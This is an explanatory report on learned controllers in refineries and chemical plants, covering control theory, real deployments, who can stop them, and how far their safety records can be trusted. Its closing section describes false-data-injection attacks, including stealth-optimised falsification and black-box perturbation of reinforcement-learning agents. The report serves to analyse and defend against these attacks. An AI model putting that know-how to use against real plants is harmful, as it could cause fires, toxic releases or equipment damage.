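# AI-based industrial process control: security and accountability threats for operators

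## What changes when a learned model controls an industrial process?

AI-based industrial process control uses models trained on data to choose the settings of valves, heaters and pumps in plants that run continuously, such as refineries, chemical works and water utilities. Computers have run such plants for decades, using conventional controllers that follow rules written by engineers. A learned controller instead follows a rule that a training procedure has fitted to plant records or a simulation.

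In this field, "operator" can mean the plant operator, which is the company that runs the plant and is accountable for it, or the control-room operator, who watches the process and can intervene. Both depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment.

### The level in a distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Feed enters a tall vessel, where a heater at the base (the reboiler) boils part of the liquid. Vapour rises to a condenser, which turns it back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as the light product (the distillate), and the rest, called reflux, runs back down. Heavier liquid collects at the base and leaves through a valve as the bottoms product.

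The liquid level at the base of a distillation column needs constant attention. King, in *Practical Process Control Part 10*, treats level as a measure of inventory: whatever enters as feed must leave as product, and a steady level shows that it does. The base fills if the bottoms valve is too far closed and runs dry if it is too far open. Because the level does not settle by itself, Skogestad (2006), in *The dos and don’ts of distillation column control*, puts it among the first things a control system must stabilise.

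A feedback loop does this work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the loop's parts in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, a controller uses the measurement and a target (the setpoint) to calculate a correction, and an actuator such as a valve makes it. If the gauge reads 55% against a setpoint of 50%, the controller opens the bottoms valve slightly, more liquid leaves, and the next reading is lower. The controller runs in closed loop when its output moves the valve without a person approving each action. In advisory mode it only recommends a valve position, and a person decides whether to enter it.

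The usual controller for such a loop is the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which follows one formula:

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(τ)dτ + Kd·de(t)/dt

Here u is the change in valve opening from its normal position, and e is the error, defined as level minus setpoint so that a high level opens the valve. Kp, Ki and Kd are constants that an engineer tunes. Suppose the level has been five percentage points too high for three minutes, with Kp at 2 and Ki at 0.2 per minute. The proportional term opens the valve by 2 × 5, or 10 points. The integral term, which grows while an error persists, adds 0.2 × 5 × 3, or 3 points. The derivative term responds to how fast the error changes, so it adds nothing while the level is steady. Skogestad says the proportional term alone can be enough for a column level.

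The liquid level at the bottom of a distillation column is harder to control when the bottoms flow is only a small fraction of the feed. The valve on that flow cannot hold the level, so the engineer has to use the reboiler's heat instead. King points out that more heat raises the level at first, because it produces more vapour bubbles, which push liquid into the column. The level falls only later, as liquid boils away. A PID controller responds to the initial rise by adding still more heat, which makes the loop unstable unless an engineer has tuned the controller to act very slowly.

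Model predictive control (MPC) handles such delays by calculating ahead. The controller contains a mathematical model of the process, f, and at each step it solves a small optimisation problem over the next N steps:

minimise Σ [(hₖ − 50)² + λ(Δuₖ)²]

subject to hₖ₊₁ = f(recent measurements, planned moves) and 20 ≤ hₖ ≤ 80

The first term penalises distance between the predicted level h and its setpoint. The second penalises abrupt moves, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The last condition keeps the predicted level between 20% and 80%. The controller applies only the first planned move, then takes a new measurement and solves the problem again. If its model of the reboiler is good, its plan accounts for the misleading early rise. MPC typically sits above the PID loops and sends them setpoints, as *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) describes,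 so a plant that adopts MPC still has PID controllers moving its valves.

### The computers around the loop

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that stores instructions for logic, timing and PID control and runs them close to the equipment. A distributed control system (DCS) connects many local controllers to a supervisory computer, which sends them setpoints and collects their data. Control-room operators work from the DCS screens. The historian is the database that stores the plant's past measurements, and it often supplies the training data for a learned controller.

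The safety instrumented system (SIS) has the narrower job of bringing the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit, for instance by cutting the reboiler's heat when the base runs nearly dry. It consists of sensors, logic and final elements such as valves. NIST notes that engineers historically kept the SIS physically and logically separate from ordinary control so that it would still work when the ordinary controller failed. Some modern designs let the two communicate.

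Engineers place most of this equipment on the Purdue model, a reference scheme from the 1990s that runs from field devices up to the business network. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States.

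| Level | Equipment | In the column | Typical AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level gauge, bottoms valve | Source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The PID loop on the level | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | DCS, operator screens | The screen that shows the level and its setpoint | Early warning of equipment faults |
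| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, production-management systems | Years of stored level readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5: business networks | Corporate IT | Production plans, energy costs | Language models and AI agents for business processes |

CISA places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. A model that controls the liquid level in the column ultimately moves a valve at level 0, wherever its software runs.

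### How engineers make a learned controller

Reinforcement learning is the most direct method. The state is the set of measurements that describe the process at one moment, such as the level, feed rate, temperatures and steam flow. The action is whatever the controller can change, and the reward is a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, often a neural network, meaning a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected cumulative reward:

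J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E denotes an average over the disturbances that may affect the process, and γ, slightly below 1, gives near rewards more weight than distant ones. The method can cope with the reboiler because it adds up future rewards. The early rise in level reduces the reward, but the later fall increases it by more, so a policy that allows the rise achieves a higher total. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) expresses the same idea recursively, with the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state.

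The engineer expresses most of their intentions through the reward. One for the column might be r = −(h − 50)² − 10s, where s is the steam used in that step, in tonnes. Under this formula, a level five points off target lowers the reward by 25, as much as using 2.5 tonnes of steam. Training therefore favours a policy that lets the level drift five points whenever this saves more than 2.5 tonnes. This trade-off follows from the weight of 10 on steam, even though nobody wrote it as a rule. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology called reward design the key to reinforcement learning in a statement from the automation supplier Yokogawa (2023). *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which draws on a real deployment at a research factory, lists reward weighting among the main difficulties, along with delayed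 rewards and conditions that no sensor measures.

Training usually takes place in a simulator because a policy improves by trying actions, some of which are bad. The training program applies an untrained policy to a simulated column, records the rewards, adjusts the weights towards actions that scored well, and repeats. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* describes how Yokogawa used about 30 learning trials on a plant simulator, followed by checks against historical records and live data. The policy also learns the simulator's errors about the column unless those checks catch them.

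Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller without experiments, using only records stored in the plant's historian, so those records limit what the controller can learn. If control-room operators always opened the bottoms valve when the level reached 70%, the records contain no case in which it stayed shut, and the training program has to estimate what would have happened. *HOFLON* (2025), a proposal for controlling plant start-ups, identifies this as the key challenge of the method. The errors in these estimates do not average out, because training looks for the best-scoring action and so drifts towards untried actions whose merits it has overestimated (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, 2025). One remedy, conservative Q-learning, deliberately gives low scores to actions missing from the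 data.

Records are also a poor way to test the finished policy. The standard technique reweights each recorded run by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. Bloor and colleagues observe that most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always respond to a given state in the same way. Wherever the new policy would act differently, the weight drops to zero and the record gives no information about the cases an engineer most wants to check.

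A second method keeps the MPC optimisation and replaces only the process model f with a neural network trained on plant data or simulations. Engineers can still read the setpoint and the limits. Hybrid versions keep the physical equations and use the network to correct their errors. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) reports that most successful applications of MPC still relied on models built from physics and that few hybrid models had reached industry. It also reports that learned models were far better established as soft sensors, which estimate hard-to-measure quantities, such as product purity, from quantities that are easy to measure. A conventional controller that acts on a soft sensor's estimate already has a learned component in its control loop.

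The newest approach uses language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through other tools. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), software converts plant data into descriptions of events, and the agents respond with commands in a fixed format that other programs execute. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested an agent on a simulated 40-stage distillation column. Every five minutes, the language model received the column's state and returned two purity targets with a written reason. Ordinary proportional loops continued to control the liquid levels.

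The agent accumulated roughly a third of the error of a well-tuned MPC, or less, when it had to reach new targets away from the column's normal operating point, but about ten times the MPC's error when it had to hold the column steady against disturbances. A level controller mostly steadies a process against disturbances, so the experiment supports using such an agent to choose targets but not to control the level.

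### Three places in the control chain

How a model is trained does not determine how much control it has over the plant. A policy for the column could hold any of three positions.

When a learned model acts only as an adviser, it displays a recommendation such as "open the bottoms valve to 46%", and the control-room operator enters the figure or ignores it. A wrong recommendation affects the process only if the operator accepts it.

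When the model acts as a supervisor, it changes the setpoint, say from 50% to 55%, and a PID loop moves the valve. This relies on the layering Skogestad describes, in which fast loops at the bottom keep the plant from drifting and slower layers above adjust their setpoints. The PID loop will drive the process toward a bad setpoint just as it would toward a good one. However, it keeps correcting disturbances between the model's decisions, and engineers can limit the range of setpoints it accepts.

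In direct control, the model sets the valve position itself, without a conventional control loop. Between the model and the equipment are only whatever limits, alarms and shutdown systems the engineers have kept. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A plant can move from using a model for advice to giving it direct control. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes this change on a column at ENEOS Materials in Japan, where operators first entered the model's recommendations by hand and later let it act alone.

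Some designs fall between these positions. Reinforcement learning can tune a PID controller's three constants while the PID formula still controls the valve. Lawrence and colleagues describe this approach in a laboratory trial on a two-tank system. The learned part is only three numbers, which an engineer can read and reject if they look wrong.

### How a learned controller differs from a written one

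An engineer can use a PID controller's formula to work out what it will do if the level reaches 90%, or any other value. With a neural-network policy, the engineer can compute the output for one particular state, but that result guarantees little about the output at the same level with a colder feed. The engineer can inspect all the weights, but none of them corresponds to a rule such as "open the valve when the level is high". There is also no written specification to compare them with, because the policy's behaviour came from the data, the simulator and the reward. According to CISA, this makes it harder for staff to diagnose and correct errors and to audit the system.

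A learned controller also changes how engineers correct faults. An engineer can adjust a PID controller's response by changing a constant, but adjusting a learned policy's response generally means changing the reward or the data and training again. Retraining may alter the policy's behaviour in states where the engineer did not intend to change it.

A learned model's predictions become uncertain outside the range of its training data. Lawrence and colleagues note that a model built on physical laws may still hold in conditions nobody has recorded, whereas a purely data-driven model may not be valid far beyond the recorded conditions. The plant can also leave the training range gradually as equipment ages or feedstock changes, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called model drift. Changed conditions affect PID controllers too. Rosenthal carefully tuned one at a column's normal feed rate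 and found that its constants did not carry over to rates 20% higher or lower. But even a badly tuned level loop opens the valve further when the level is higher, while a neural network in unfamiliar conditions is not guaranteed to move the valve in the right direction unless its designers built in that guarantee.

Reinforcement learning is also weak at enforcing hard limits. MPC includes them in the problem it solves at every step. Standard reinforcement learning has no equivalent, and Bloor and colleagues explain that the usual extension only keeps the average violation over many runs below a threshold. A policy could satisfy that condition and still flood the column on one run. Researchers are developing stricter methods, including some that solve a constrained optimisation before each action, which brings reinforcement learning closer to MPC.

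MPC partly resembles a learned controller, because engineers commonly fit its process model to plant data and its performance depends heavily on that model's accuracy. In Rosenthal's simulations, a linear MPC beat the PID controller in all five test scenarios at the normal operating point, with about a seventh of the total error. But no single tuning worked best both at that point and away from it, because the MPC's model was a linear approximation of a nonlinear process. Conventional plants have therefore long used controllers that rely on fitted models and lose accuracy outside a certain range.

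The difference is partly one of degree and depends on how much of the controller came from training. A conventional MPC keeps its process model, objective and limits separate, so an engineer can examine or change each one alone. Replacing the process model with a neural network makes that part opaque. A reinforcement-learning policy merges all three into a single set of weights. A language-model agent differs even more from a conventional controller, because its developers train it mostly on general text and, as CISA notes, usually build in randomness, so the same readings can produce different instructions.

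### Safety, security, accountability and liability

Safety concerns physical harm to people and property, while security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and computer systems. CISA makes the same distinction. A stuck gauge that lets the column overflow is a safety failure but not a security failure. An intruder who copies the historian's data breaches security without endangering anyone, but one who falsifies the level reading compromises both security and safety.

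Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and answer for its consequences. Legal liability is exposure to compensation or penalties that a court or regulator can enforce. A plant operator may have to account to its neighbours for an overflow even if it legally owes them nothing. A supplier may owe damages under a contract without explaining why its model kept the valve shut.

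## Where do learned models already control plants, and how freely?

Learned models already move valves in working refineries, chemical plants and gas plants, though usually on just one unit of a plant. The best-documented case is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, where a reinforcement-learning controller has set two valves since January 2022. Models elsewhere range from those that only display advice to one that adjusts 13 valves at once.

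### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The Yokkaichi column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons that boil at almost the same temperature. The business belonged to JSR Corporation when the project began in August 2020 and became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Running the column well means holding the liquid level steady and keeping the product pure while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. These aims conflict, and a sudden change in air temperature from rain or snow makes them harder to balance.

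Plant staff had tried and failed to automate the task with the DCS and with advanced process control (the industry's name for MPC and similar methods), so control-room operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. According to Control Global, ENEOS Materials picked the column for this reason. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in its production technology department, said the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked. Because the learned controller replaced manual control, its results do not show whether it would outperform a PID or MPC loop on a task that those can handle.

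Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator that drew on the plant's design information and data. It then checked the controller against past records, including what it would have done when problems occurred. Yokogawa (2022) also lists veteran operators' satisfaction with the controller's instructions as a check. If the engineers found its behaviour hard to explain or saw no clear energy saving, they trained it again.

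For the next six months the controller ran in advisory mode, and operators typed the recommendations they accepted into the DCS. This tested the controller on the real column at little risk, but the test was incomplete because nobody learned what the rejected recommendations would have done.

The AI controlled the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At the previous rate, people would have adjusted them more than 3,000 times in that period. Nobody took over manually, and all the product met its specification. However, in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's production staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had the means to stop it but were apparently unsure whether they were allowed to.

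This is direct control, because the controller sets the valve positions itself, but it operates under several restraints. According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits constrain the controller's output, and plant staff describe a working range of plus or minus 5% around the target level. The existing alarms stay active, as do the interlocks, which block an action unless preset conditions hold. The two companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

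Control-room operators can switch the controller off and return to ordinary DCS operation. On this column, ordinary operation meant a person adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, because no conventional controller had managed the job. The fallback therefore depends on having people who still know how to adjust the valves by hand.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after running it for about another year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control had used to maintain the liquid level. This is a large saving, but it covers only one column's heating, and the comparison is with manual control rather than another automatic controller. By Sakura's 2026 talk, the system had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and he reported no model-related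 problems.

It is unclear whether the same model controlled the plant for all four years. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa stressed that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's later customer story says that a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after a shutdown, and that plant staff were working on further refinements. Both accounts could be true if they describe different shutdowns. If engineers did replace the model during the four years, the record reflects the performance of a system that people monitored and corrected more than that of a single trained policy.

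Yokogawa now sells a version that is set up slightly differently. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Yokogawa's software uses two years of a customer's process history to build a simulator and train a controller off-site. The trained controller runs on a separate computer, the Control AI Station, between the supervisory and site-wide levels of the plant network. It exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a common industrial communication standard. The controller therefore runs two or three levels above the valves it moves and depends on a network connection to reach them.

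### Larger units under direct control

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm on a more hazardous process. Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia removes acid gases, such as toxic hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas by washing it with a liquid amine. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents (learned controllers, not language models) that directly control this process. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator, then gave them control of one section after another in three phases until they ran the core of the process.

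In the first results from Fadhili, the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. Aramco and Yokogawa were still evaluating the system when they announced it in October 2025. They said it worked through Yokogawa's DCS to use the plant's existing safety functions, but did not state any limits on the agents' actions or say who could switch them off.

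ENEOS Corporation, the refining company in the same group as ENEOS Materials, worked separately with the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks. Their system first ran a butadiene extraction unit at the Kawasaki refinery for two days in 2021. It has run the unit continuously since January 2023, reading 363 sensors and adjusting nine valves to control 13 quantities, including temperatures, pressures and flows, according to Preferred Networks (2023).

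In January 2024 the companies extended the approach to the refinery's atmospheric distillation unit, where crude oil is first separated. The system there reads as many as 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves (ENEOS, 2024). It also steadies the unit while the refinery switches from one crude oil to another, when operating conditions change quickly. ENEOS says the system is more stable and efficient than manual control, but its announcement gives no percentage and does not describe the limits, the interlocks or how to switch the system off.

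An experienced operator can follow a controller that moves two valves and judge whether its actions make sense. That is much harder when the controller moves 13 valves together in response to hundreds of sensors, and the published accounts of Kawasaki do not explain what replaces the operator's check.

### Setpoints and advice

Refineries more often let a learned model choose setpoints and leave conventional loops to move the valves. Imubit, a US company, sells such a system. Its developers first use years of operating records and laboratory samples to build soft sensors, which estimate product qualities that the refinery measures only slowly. They train a neural network on historical data to simulate the process, then use reinforcement learning on that simulator to find profitable settings, according to PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025). In operation, the controller issues new setpoints every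 few minutes within safety and equipment constraints, according to PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026). Imubit promises refiners "full operator controllability", which presumably includes switching the system off, but the phrase is a sales description, not a specification.

The Chinese automation supplier SUPCON installed a model called TPT at Jingbo Petrochemical in Shandong for a wide range of tasks. TPT is a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) trained on time series instead of text. Software agents built on it handle crude switching, changes of bitumen grade, quality prediction, alarms and optimisation. Before TPT, 99.83% of the plant's control already ran automatically, but a change of crude still took eight hours and more than 100 manual operations because someone had to set the targets for the automatic loops.

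That changeover is now automatic, according to Sina Finance's *人民日报报道* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the project. Furnace outlet temperatures, which used to vary by 2°C either way, now stay within 1°C. Zhao Peihui, a process engineer at the plant, said his job had changed from operating to supervising. The account does not specify whether the agents send setpoints or move valves directly, when they started, or who can overrule them.

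The figures from Jingbo also need care. The account first presents a 90% cut in alarms and an annual benefit of more than 5 million yuan as verifiable results, but later describes the alarm figure as an estimate and the benefit as an expected gain of about 5 million yuan.

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, uses its COMPAS system in advisory mode, showing operators a recommended operating point on a dashboard. The system helps run plants at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, including units that separate 1-butene from similar molecules. Because historical records cover only a fraction of the states a plant can reach, engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions with a physical model. They checked the simulation against plant data and trained neural networks to reproduce its results in under a second.

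Evonik reports about 6% less steam per unit of product in the first applications and expects savings of 9–18% in the long term. A plant can therefore benefit from a learned model without giving it control. Comparing this 6% with the 40% at Yokkaichi is a poor way to judge the value of closing the loop, because the processes and baselines differ.

Outside the process industries, Google has moved a learned model from advice to control. In 2016 it used neural networks from its subsidiary DeepMind to recommend settings for data-centre cooling, and in 2018 it announced that the system was applying the settings itself. Google said that the local control system checked each instruction against limits and that staff could turn off AI control at any time. Mistakes are far less dangerous in server cooling than in oil refining, because overheated computers can usually shut down without endangering anyone.

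### Products announced and plants in operation

It can be hard to tell whether a product has been deployed, as with Honeywell's Experion Cognition. In June 2025 Honeywell and the petrochemical company Borouge announced a trial of AI-run operations at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. By January 2026 they had completed a proof of concept in a live production environment. The reported benefits are projections from the trial, not measured savings. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that the results "indicate the potential" for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs.

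Honeywell (2026) launched Experion Cognition in June, with sales to begin in the third quarter. Jim Masso, Honeywell's head of process automation, said that it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". Borouge was more cautious and promised further work to demonstrate the technology and assess where else to use it. Experion Cognition recommends actions and makes some decisions automatically, but Honeywell does not specify in its announcement which equipment the product may adjust or how a control-room operator can stop it.

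Honeywell's agents also differ from the Yokkaichi controller in that they are meant to handle abnormal situations, for which a plant's historian holds the fewest examples. In pilots, the platform predicted trouble an average of 5–10 minutes before an alarm. Honeywell expects the platform to widen each operator's responsibilities and help less experienced staff run plants, so the people supervising the agents may know less about the process than their predecessors did.

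The table orders the deployments by how much the model controls, from giving advice, to changing setpoints, to operating valves directly. Ruwais and Jingbo could belong higher or lower, because the companies have described what their systems can do only in general terms.

| Plant | What the model may change | Who can stop it | Time in operation | Who reports the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evonik Oxeno, Marl and Antwerp | Nothing directly; it recommends operating points | A person decides each time | In use by November 2026; start not stated | Plant operator |
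| Borouge, Ruwais | Some automatic decisions; scope not stated | Not stated | Trials in 2025; proof of concept complete by January 2026 | Supplier and plant operator |
| Refineries using Imubit | Setpoints, every few minutes, within constraints | Control-room operators, according to the supplier | Varies by site | Mostly the supplier |
| Jingbo Petrochemical, Shandong | Crude and grade changeovers, other operating settings | Not stated | In use by November 2026; start not stated | Supplier and plant operator |
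| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Two valves, within rule-based limits | Control-room operators | Since January 2022, with shutdowns | Supplier and plant operator |
| ENEOS, Kawasaki (butadiene) | Nine valves | Not stated | Since January 2023 | Supplier and plant operator |
| ENEOS, Kawasaki (crude oil) | 13 valves | Not stated | Since January 2024 | Supplier and plant operator |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Core of the acid gas removal unit | Not stated | Announced October 2025 | Supplier and plant operator |

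Among the plants that a model controls directly, only the one with the narrowest task has a public explanation of how people can stop the model. The others may well have equivalent arrangements, but outsiders cannot check, including plant operators who are considering buying a similar system and have only the announcements to rely on.

The number of plants running learned controllers is uncertain because the available counts come from suppliers. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024), Imubit claimed more than 90 closed-loop applications and seven of the ten largest US refiners as customers. PTQ also reported "more than 90" a year later, so the figure may be out of date or growth may have slowed. One refinery can have several applications, so the number of plants may be smaller.

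Announcements of new customers need the same caution. Digital Refining's *Preem selects closed Loop AIO technology from Imubit* (2025) reports a purchase decision by Sweden's largest fuel company, not a running controller. SUPCON advertises TPT in 29 industries, but its chairman, Cui Shan, told investors in October 2026 that the industrial AI business was still in its commercial roll-out phase, according to Yicai's *中控技术：将继续推进TPT大模型在各行业的场景落地* (2026).

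Panellists from two suppliers, quoted in Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026), said that the Middle East was furthest ahead in industrial AI generally and that North American companies were more cautious, partly because earlier digital experiments had disappointed them. PTQ notes that many early adopters struggled to expand from a pilot to a whole plant without clear plans for governance, data quality and organisational change. Learned control is clearly in use outside the laboratory. The evidence suggests that it runs dozens of units, perhaps a few hundred, and gives no reason to think it has become the normal way to run a plant.

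### How far to trust a clean record

The companies' accounts of Yokkaichi, Kawasaki, Fadhili, Jingbo and Ruwais mention no accident or near miss caused by a learned controller, but they probably would not even if there had been a few. Nearly all are press releases, customer stories or conference talks, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage that included Control Global's article on Yokkaichi. Suppliers have little reason to publicise a failed trial, and plant operators seldom announce that they have switched a model off.

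Even the most open of these projects had no visible independent evaluator. Yokogawa built and maintained the Yokkaichi controller, while JSR evaluated its safety. Japan's industry ministry subsidised the project, whose stated purpose was to demonstrate that reinforcement learning could work safely in a plant. JSR had strong reasons to be careful, because its own staff and product were at stake, but it was also a partner in a project that both companies hoped to present as a world first.

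A learned controller began running a petrochemical column at Yokkaichi in 2022. In 2026, Borouge's chief operating officer called Ruwais the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations. That claim holds only if "autonomous operations" refers to a whole control room rather than a single unit.

Even if the Yokkaichi record is entirely accurate, four years without a serious failure is consistent with a fairly high failure rate. If failures occur at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4λ), which is still 5% when λ is 0.75, or one failure every 16 months. The record rules out a controller that fails every few weeks, but it is too short to establish the much lower rates that matter for fires and toxic releases.

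Combining data from many plants would give a stronger result. If ninety applications each ran for a year without a serious failure, the same bound would fall to about one failure per application every 30 years. This calculation works only if suppliers report every failure and agree on what counts as one, which the phrase "no model-related problems" doesn't define. It would be more useful to know how often the controller hit its rule-based limits, how often an interlock blocked it and how often operators switched it off, but the published accounts of Yokkaichi don't give these figures.

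A long record also covers only the conditions that occurred. The Yokkaichi controller has coped with summer and winter, daily changes in feedstock and modifications to the plant, which is good evidence that it tolerates ordinary disturbances. But an intruder may look for the combination of readings that the controller handles worst, and none of the published tests at Yokkaichi involved falsified measurements.

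## Can false sensor readings mislead a learned controller?

False sensor readings can mislead a learned controller, just as they can mislead any controller that acts on measurements. Engineers use the term "false data injection" for attacks in which an intruder alters measurements or commands while the plant is running. Learned controllers can make this weakness worse because they often combine many readings and may react sharply to untested combinations.

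### A gauge that reads five points high

Suppose an intruder adds five percentage points to every reading from a tank's level gauge. When the tank is at its 50% setpoint, the PID controller receives 55%, so it opens the outlet valve and drains the tank until the reading falls to 50% and the true level is 45%. A reinforcement-learning policy trained to hold the level at 50% will also settle near 45% if that gauge is its only information about the level. If the intruder keeps adding more to the reading as the tank drains, either controller will empty it.

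*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a water-treatment testbed in Singapore where ordinary PLCs run the equipment. A falsely high level reading there can keep a pump running until the tank is empty and the pump burns out. Over four days, researchers carried out 36 attacks on the testbed, some intended to overflow tanks or break pipes.

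An attack on a conventional controller can also be well hidden. Ye and Tang (2025), in *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems*, treat the choice of false data as an optimisation problem in which the attacker maximises

D(process) − λ·D(readings)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. The first term compares normal operation with operation under attack for the process and its estimated state, and the second makes the same comparison for the sensor readings. An attack is more disruptive when the first term is large and harder to detect when the second is small. The attacker sets λ according to how much they value staying hidden.

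Ye and Tang simulated two chemical reactors in series under a conventional linear controller. Raising the attack parameter λ made the attack harder to detect but less disruptive. Above a λ of about 11, the chance of detection kept falling, but the effect on the controller's estimates barely shrank. False readings from the first reactor gave the attacker a better trade-off between stealth and disruption than those from the second, probably because the first feeds the second. The simulated attacker knew the complete process model, which few real intruders would, and the model was a linear approximation that holds only near normal conditions.

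### Small changes across many inputs

A controller with one input can only be wrong about one thing. A controller with many inputs allows an attacker to combine changes that are each too small to notice. Let the inputs be x₁ to xₙ and the output u, such as a valve position. The gain gᵢ is the amount by which u changes when xᵢ rises by one unit. For small alterations δᵢ,

Δu ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

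If the attacker can alter each reading by at most e, the output moves furthest when they raise every reading that has a positive gain and lower every reading that has a negative one. All the terms then have the same sign:

largest |Δu| ≈ e(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

If a policy has 40 inputs, each with a gain of 0.05, an attacker who raises every reading by 1% of its range moves the output by 40 × 0.05 × 1%, or 2%. Ordinary noise has much less effect because most of it cancels out. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1%, the output has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √40 × 1%, or about 0.3%.

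The coordinated change is therefore about six times as large as the typical effect of noise. That ratio is √40, the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows as inputs are added. ENEOS's controller on the crude unit at Kawasaki reads as many as 930 sensors. If their gains were all equal, which is unlikely, the ratio would be about 30. A controller can therefore cope well with years of ordinary sensor noise and still be vulnerable to a deliberate pattern of errors of the same size.

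The attacker needs access to all 40 readings to produce the full 2% change. With four of them, the change would be only 0.2%. But the attacker may not have to break into 40 instruments to alter 40 readings. Yokogawa's packaged controller, for example, gets its data from the DCS over a network connection, and an intruder who controlled that connection could alter every reading on its way to the model. An MPC server that receives its data over a network has the same weakness.

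By the same arithmetic, the output of a linear controller with 40 inputs and gains of 0.05 would also move by 2%. But its gains are constants, so an engineer can add up their absolute values once to find the worst case for every state. The gains of an MPC can change when its plan reaches a limit, but the engineer can still calculate them from the process model and the limits.

A neural policy's gains vary from state to state, and this variation is not documented anywhere. The gain on one temperature might be 0.05 almost everywhere but 3 in a narrow band where the training data were sparse. Within that band, a 1% error in the temperature reading would move the output by 3%. Engineers cannot check every state for such bands, because testing every combination of just ten values for each of 40 inputs would take 10⁴⁰ tests.

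Feedback can correct a valve error caused by an attacker before it leads to an accident. In a tank with steady inflow, opening the outlet valve too far lowers the true level, and the controller responds by closing the valve again. If the controller's gain on the level is 2, the level has to fall by one point to cancel a two-point error in the valve position. If the gain is 0.05, the level has to fall by 40 points. A policy that draws on many inputs and responds weakly to the level is therefore more vulnerable than one that responds to it strongly.

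### MPC and learned controllers under the same attack

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) compares conventional and learned controllers in simulated power grids. The controllers adjusted generators and batteries to keep voltages and line loads within limits. The conventional controller was a model predictive controller (MPC) with an approximate model of the grid. The two learned controllers were reinforcement-learning agents trained with the standard algorithms PPO and A2C.

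The attacker could submit inputs to an agent and observe its outputs, but could not inspect its weights. The attacker estimated the gains by moving each input slightly up and down and comparing the outputs, then altered the measurements by up to 5% in the direction that most distorted the agent's actions. The table gives the average reward over 200 test cases, where values closer to zero are better. A bus is a connection point in the grid.

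| Controller | 6 buses, no attack | 6 buses, random noise | 6 buses, attack | 39 buses, no attack | 39 buses, random noise | 39 buses, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

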